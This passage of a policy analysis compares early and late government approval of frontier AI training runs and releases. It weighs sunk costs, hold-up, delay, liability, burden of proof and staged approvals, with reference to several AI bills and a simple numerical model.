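A regulator would block only some runs, and would try to identify the dangerous ones before training, when there is no model to test. Developers can use formulas called scaling laws to predict how a model's general performance will improve with more computing power. Particular abilities are harder to predict. Some appear suddenly, and Salvador concedes that the available forecasting methods may miss these. Developers can also add abilities later, through more training or by connecting the model to other tools. CFG uses this as an argument against relying on tests before release, but it is a bigger problem for a review before training.

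An unreliable early review can still be worth having if the later decision is weak. Suppose the review blocks half of the dangerous projects in the example and a tenth of the safe ones before developers pay for training. The table shows the average value of a project with and without the review.

| | Officials later refuse 50% of dangerous models | Officials later refuse 90% |
|---|---|---|
| No early review | −2.0 | 5.2 |
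| Early review blocks 50% of dangerous and 10% of safe projects | 1.9 | 5.5 |
| Early review blocks 50% of dangerous and 30% of safe projects | 0.4 | 4.0 |

If the late decision is strong, the early review adds little even if it rarely makes mistakes, and it does harm unless it is at least 3.6 times as likely to block a dangerous project as a safe one. If the late decision is weak, even the more error-prone review is an improvement.

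Salvador tries to improve forecasts by giving developers a reason to be honest. If a developer predicts too much ability, it has to pay for safety measures it doesn't need. If it predicts too little, the regulator may pause the run when a test shows the model ahead of its forecast. This would help with abilities that someone has thought to test for. CFG instead wants governments to decide which kinds of system are too risky to build, such as agents that plan over long periods. That requires less forecasting, but officials would still have to know which designs are dangerous.

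### Money spent before the run

An early decision avoids sunk-cost pressure only if it comes before the spending. AI developers order chips and build data centers long before they start a particular training run. By the time a company applied for permission to train, it would already have made its largest commitments.

This objection is weak for a single run because the company can reuse the chips. It is much stronger if officials want to stop every run above a certain size, because they would face pressure to protect the value of the largest data centers. That pressure would exist under a permit system, the SAFE AI Act's limits on development or a ban on superintelligence.

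A government could decide earlier still, before anyone builds the data center. Officials would then know even less about the danger, because the same building can train a harmless model or a dangerous one. But they could usefully check the building's security at that point. Salvador proposes something similar, based on the FAA's procedure for certifying aircraft factories.

### How an early permit could bind the later decision

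Developers would usually need approval before release as well as before training. Approving the training could make it harder for the government to refuse the release, just as each partial permit in Germany made it harder for a state to refuse the next. A developer that spent hundreds of millions of dollars on a run the government had approved would have a better claim to release the model than one that never sought approval for its run.

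In the example, this could cancel the benefit of the early review. Suppose officials would refuse 90 percent of dangerous models if they had never approved training, but only 70 percent if they had. The average value of a project then falls from 5.2 to 3.7, even with the more accurate early review.

The US Constitution requires the government to follow fair procedures before it takes away something to which a person or company is entitled. Mark and Scher consider the resulting legal risk to an approval system small, but advise regulators to state clearly what a developer is entitled to and when that entitlement begins. A law could provide that permission to train gives no right to release, much as the AEC told the builders of Fermi 1 that permission to build gave no right to operate. This would help against a legal claim, but less against the sympathy that Senator Humphrey expected for a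 company in that position.

The wording of the permit might matter more. Officials could model it on permission for a drug trial rather than a construction permit, and describe it as permission to find out, under secure conditions, what a model can do. Salvador's scheme is less careful about this, because the regulator and the developer would discuss an acceptable timetable before training, based partly on the developer's preferred release date. The regulator would then begin by helping to plan a release that it might later have to refuse.

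Castro's concern about political interference is partly about hold-up. Castro argues that Anthropic's dispute with the Department of War would have gone very differently if the government could have held up all of the company's releases. An early decision would give officials less leverage, because the developer would not yet have paid for training. But this protects developers only if the early decision replaces the late one. If developers need both approvals, officials keep all their leverage over the finished model and gain some before training.

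### Delay and foreign competitors

The delay from a slow review can cost more than the training run. Castro notes that the FAA takes five to nine years to review the safety of a new aircraft, while AI companies often develop a model in months. Mark and Scher, who favor approval, call slow federal procedure the largest obstacle to it. Even the NRC's quick review at Clinch River took longer than Anthropic expected many competitors would need to match its most capable models.

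In the example, suppose that the more accurate early review delays every project, cutting a model's benefit from 10 to 9. If officials later refuse 90 percent of dangerous models, the early review lowers the average value from 5.2 to about 4.8. If they refuse only half, it still raises the average from −2 to 1.1.

Some of the delay is avoidable. Officials could review a project while the developer was still preparing its data and chips, and they would have few projects to review. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), a commentary on one plan for evaluations before release, counts roughly five frontier developers and suggests that government testers might be faster and more independent than a new private industry. But it warns that the requirement would be only as effective as CAISI's capacity allowed. A short deadline would protect developers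 from delay, but if a model could go ahead once the deadline passed without a decision, an understaffed agency would approve models by default.

Foreign competition weakens the case for refusing at either stage. If there is an even chance that a foreign developer would release an equally dangerous model anyway, an American refusal prevents only half of the expected harm. The table above shows this case in the row where the harm is 50 and the threshold falls to 0.13. This objection is weaker if the American model is well ahead, or if thieves would have used it to help foreign developers catch up.

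### Strengthening the decision before release

Governments could instead try to raise q, so that a late refusal becomes likely enough when a model is dangerous.

One way to reduce sunk-cost pressure is to fix the approval criteria before anyone knows whether the model meets them, as the NRC did for Vogtle. Officials then have less room to decide that a doubtful result is good enough. In Salvador's scheme, the regulator writes the criteria during training, when the developer is already spending money. Writing them into the training permit would protect them better from pressure, but the regulator would have to write them knowing less about the model. The larger difficulty is that "the tests don't exist yet," as the Washington Examiner opinion article *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate* puts it. Officials could still settle some questions early, such as how much harm is too much and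 who has to prove what, and choose the tests later.

Governments can also make sure that developers bear their own losses. AI developers have no captive customers, so their losses, like those of drug companies, fall mainly on investors who chose the risk. That makes it easier for regulators to refuse approval, but refusing would become harder if governments guaranteed loans for data centers or agreed to compensate companies for refusals.

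Liability for harm changes the developer's incentives instead of the regulator's. The SAFE AI Act would make developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against others, and the Institute for Security and Technology's commentary treats liability for severe harm as the way to attach consequences to a company's other duties. But a company can't pay for a catastrophe. Suppose that a model brings a benefit of 10 and might cause harm of 100, but its developer could pay at most 30. If the chance of harm is between a tenth and a third, the developer gains on average from releasing the model even though society loses. Fines can also be too small to matter. The July version of the FRONTIER Act capped them at $1 million a day for each violation, when Anthropic's revenue was running at about $129 million a day.

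A separate body making the late decision would not have to defend an earlier approval. Salvador's scheme lacks this protection because the same board decides at every stage. The July version of the FRONTIER Act divided the task among several bodies. If a licensed verifier found a model too dangerous, a state or federal attorney general could ask a court to block it. The verifier, attorney general and court would each be less exposed to the developer's complaints, but all three would have to act. If each did so four times out of five, independently of the others, they would block a dangerous model only about half the time (0.8³ ≈ 0.51), which is below the threshold of 0.61. ARI objected that this version let developers decide whether to release dangerous models, and that the market for verifiers would take years to set up.

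Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, reports that Anthropic's draft bill, which leaked in October 2026, would let the government block a model only by showing a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, argues that this could make a dangerous release legally harder to prevent than it is now. The MONITOR Act reverses the burden by keeping a model off the market until someone approves it. That protects the public when officials are unsure or slow, and it is probably worth more than an extra independent body. It also makes Castro's worries about delay and favoritism more serious.

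When a developer spends in stages, officials can stop a project before it is fully paid for, as they can with drugs. In AI, the developer can test saved versions of a model during training. If these tests caught half of the dangerous models in the example and officials stopped those runs, forbidding training would be better only if q at the final decision was below about 0.22, instead of 0.61. This is a large improvement for a modest cost, but it depends on dangerous abilities appearing before training ends. Release can also happen in stages, starting with a few vetted customers, so that officials can withhold the next step without scrapping the model. The shutdown mechanism in Lieu's bill would let officials refuse even after release, except for copies that the developer no longer controls. But a long series of approvals could create the same trouble as Germany's partial permits unless officials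 state clearly in each one what remains undecided.

Finally, a government could regulate the company instead of the model. The FRONTIER Act grew out of a longer draft, the Great American AI Act, according to *Congress moves at tech pace*. That draft required safety plans from frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, according to a Roll Call article carried by ArcaMax. FRONTIER's sponsors tied its coverage to spending on AI research, which Rep. Obernolte's office presented as a way to spare smaller companies. Such rules can cover security, internal use and testing year-round, so fewer important decisions have to wait until a finished model is losing value. But they could miss a small company that trains a dangerous model cheaply.

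Rules for companies still need a penalty that officials would be willing to use. Shutting down a leading developer would put hundreds of billions of dollars at risk, so a threat to do so would be less believable than a threat to hold back one model. Officials could more credibly order the company to pause a particular training run, or to stop using a model internally, until it fixed a problem.
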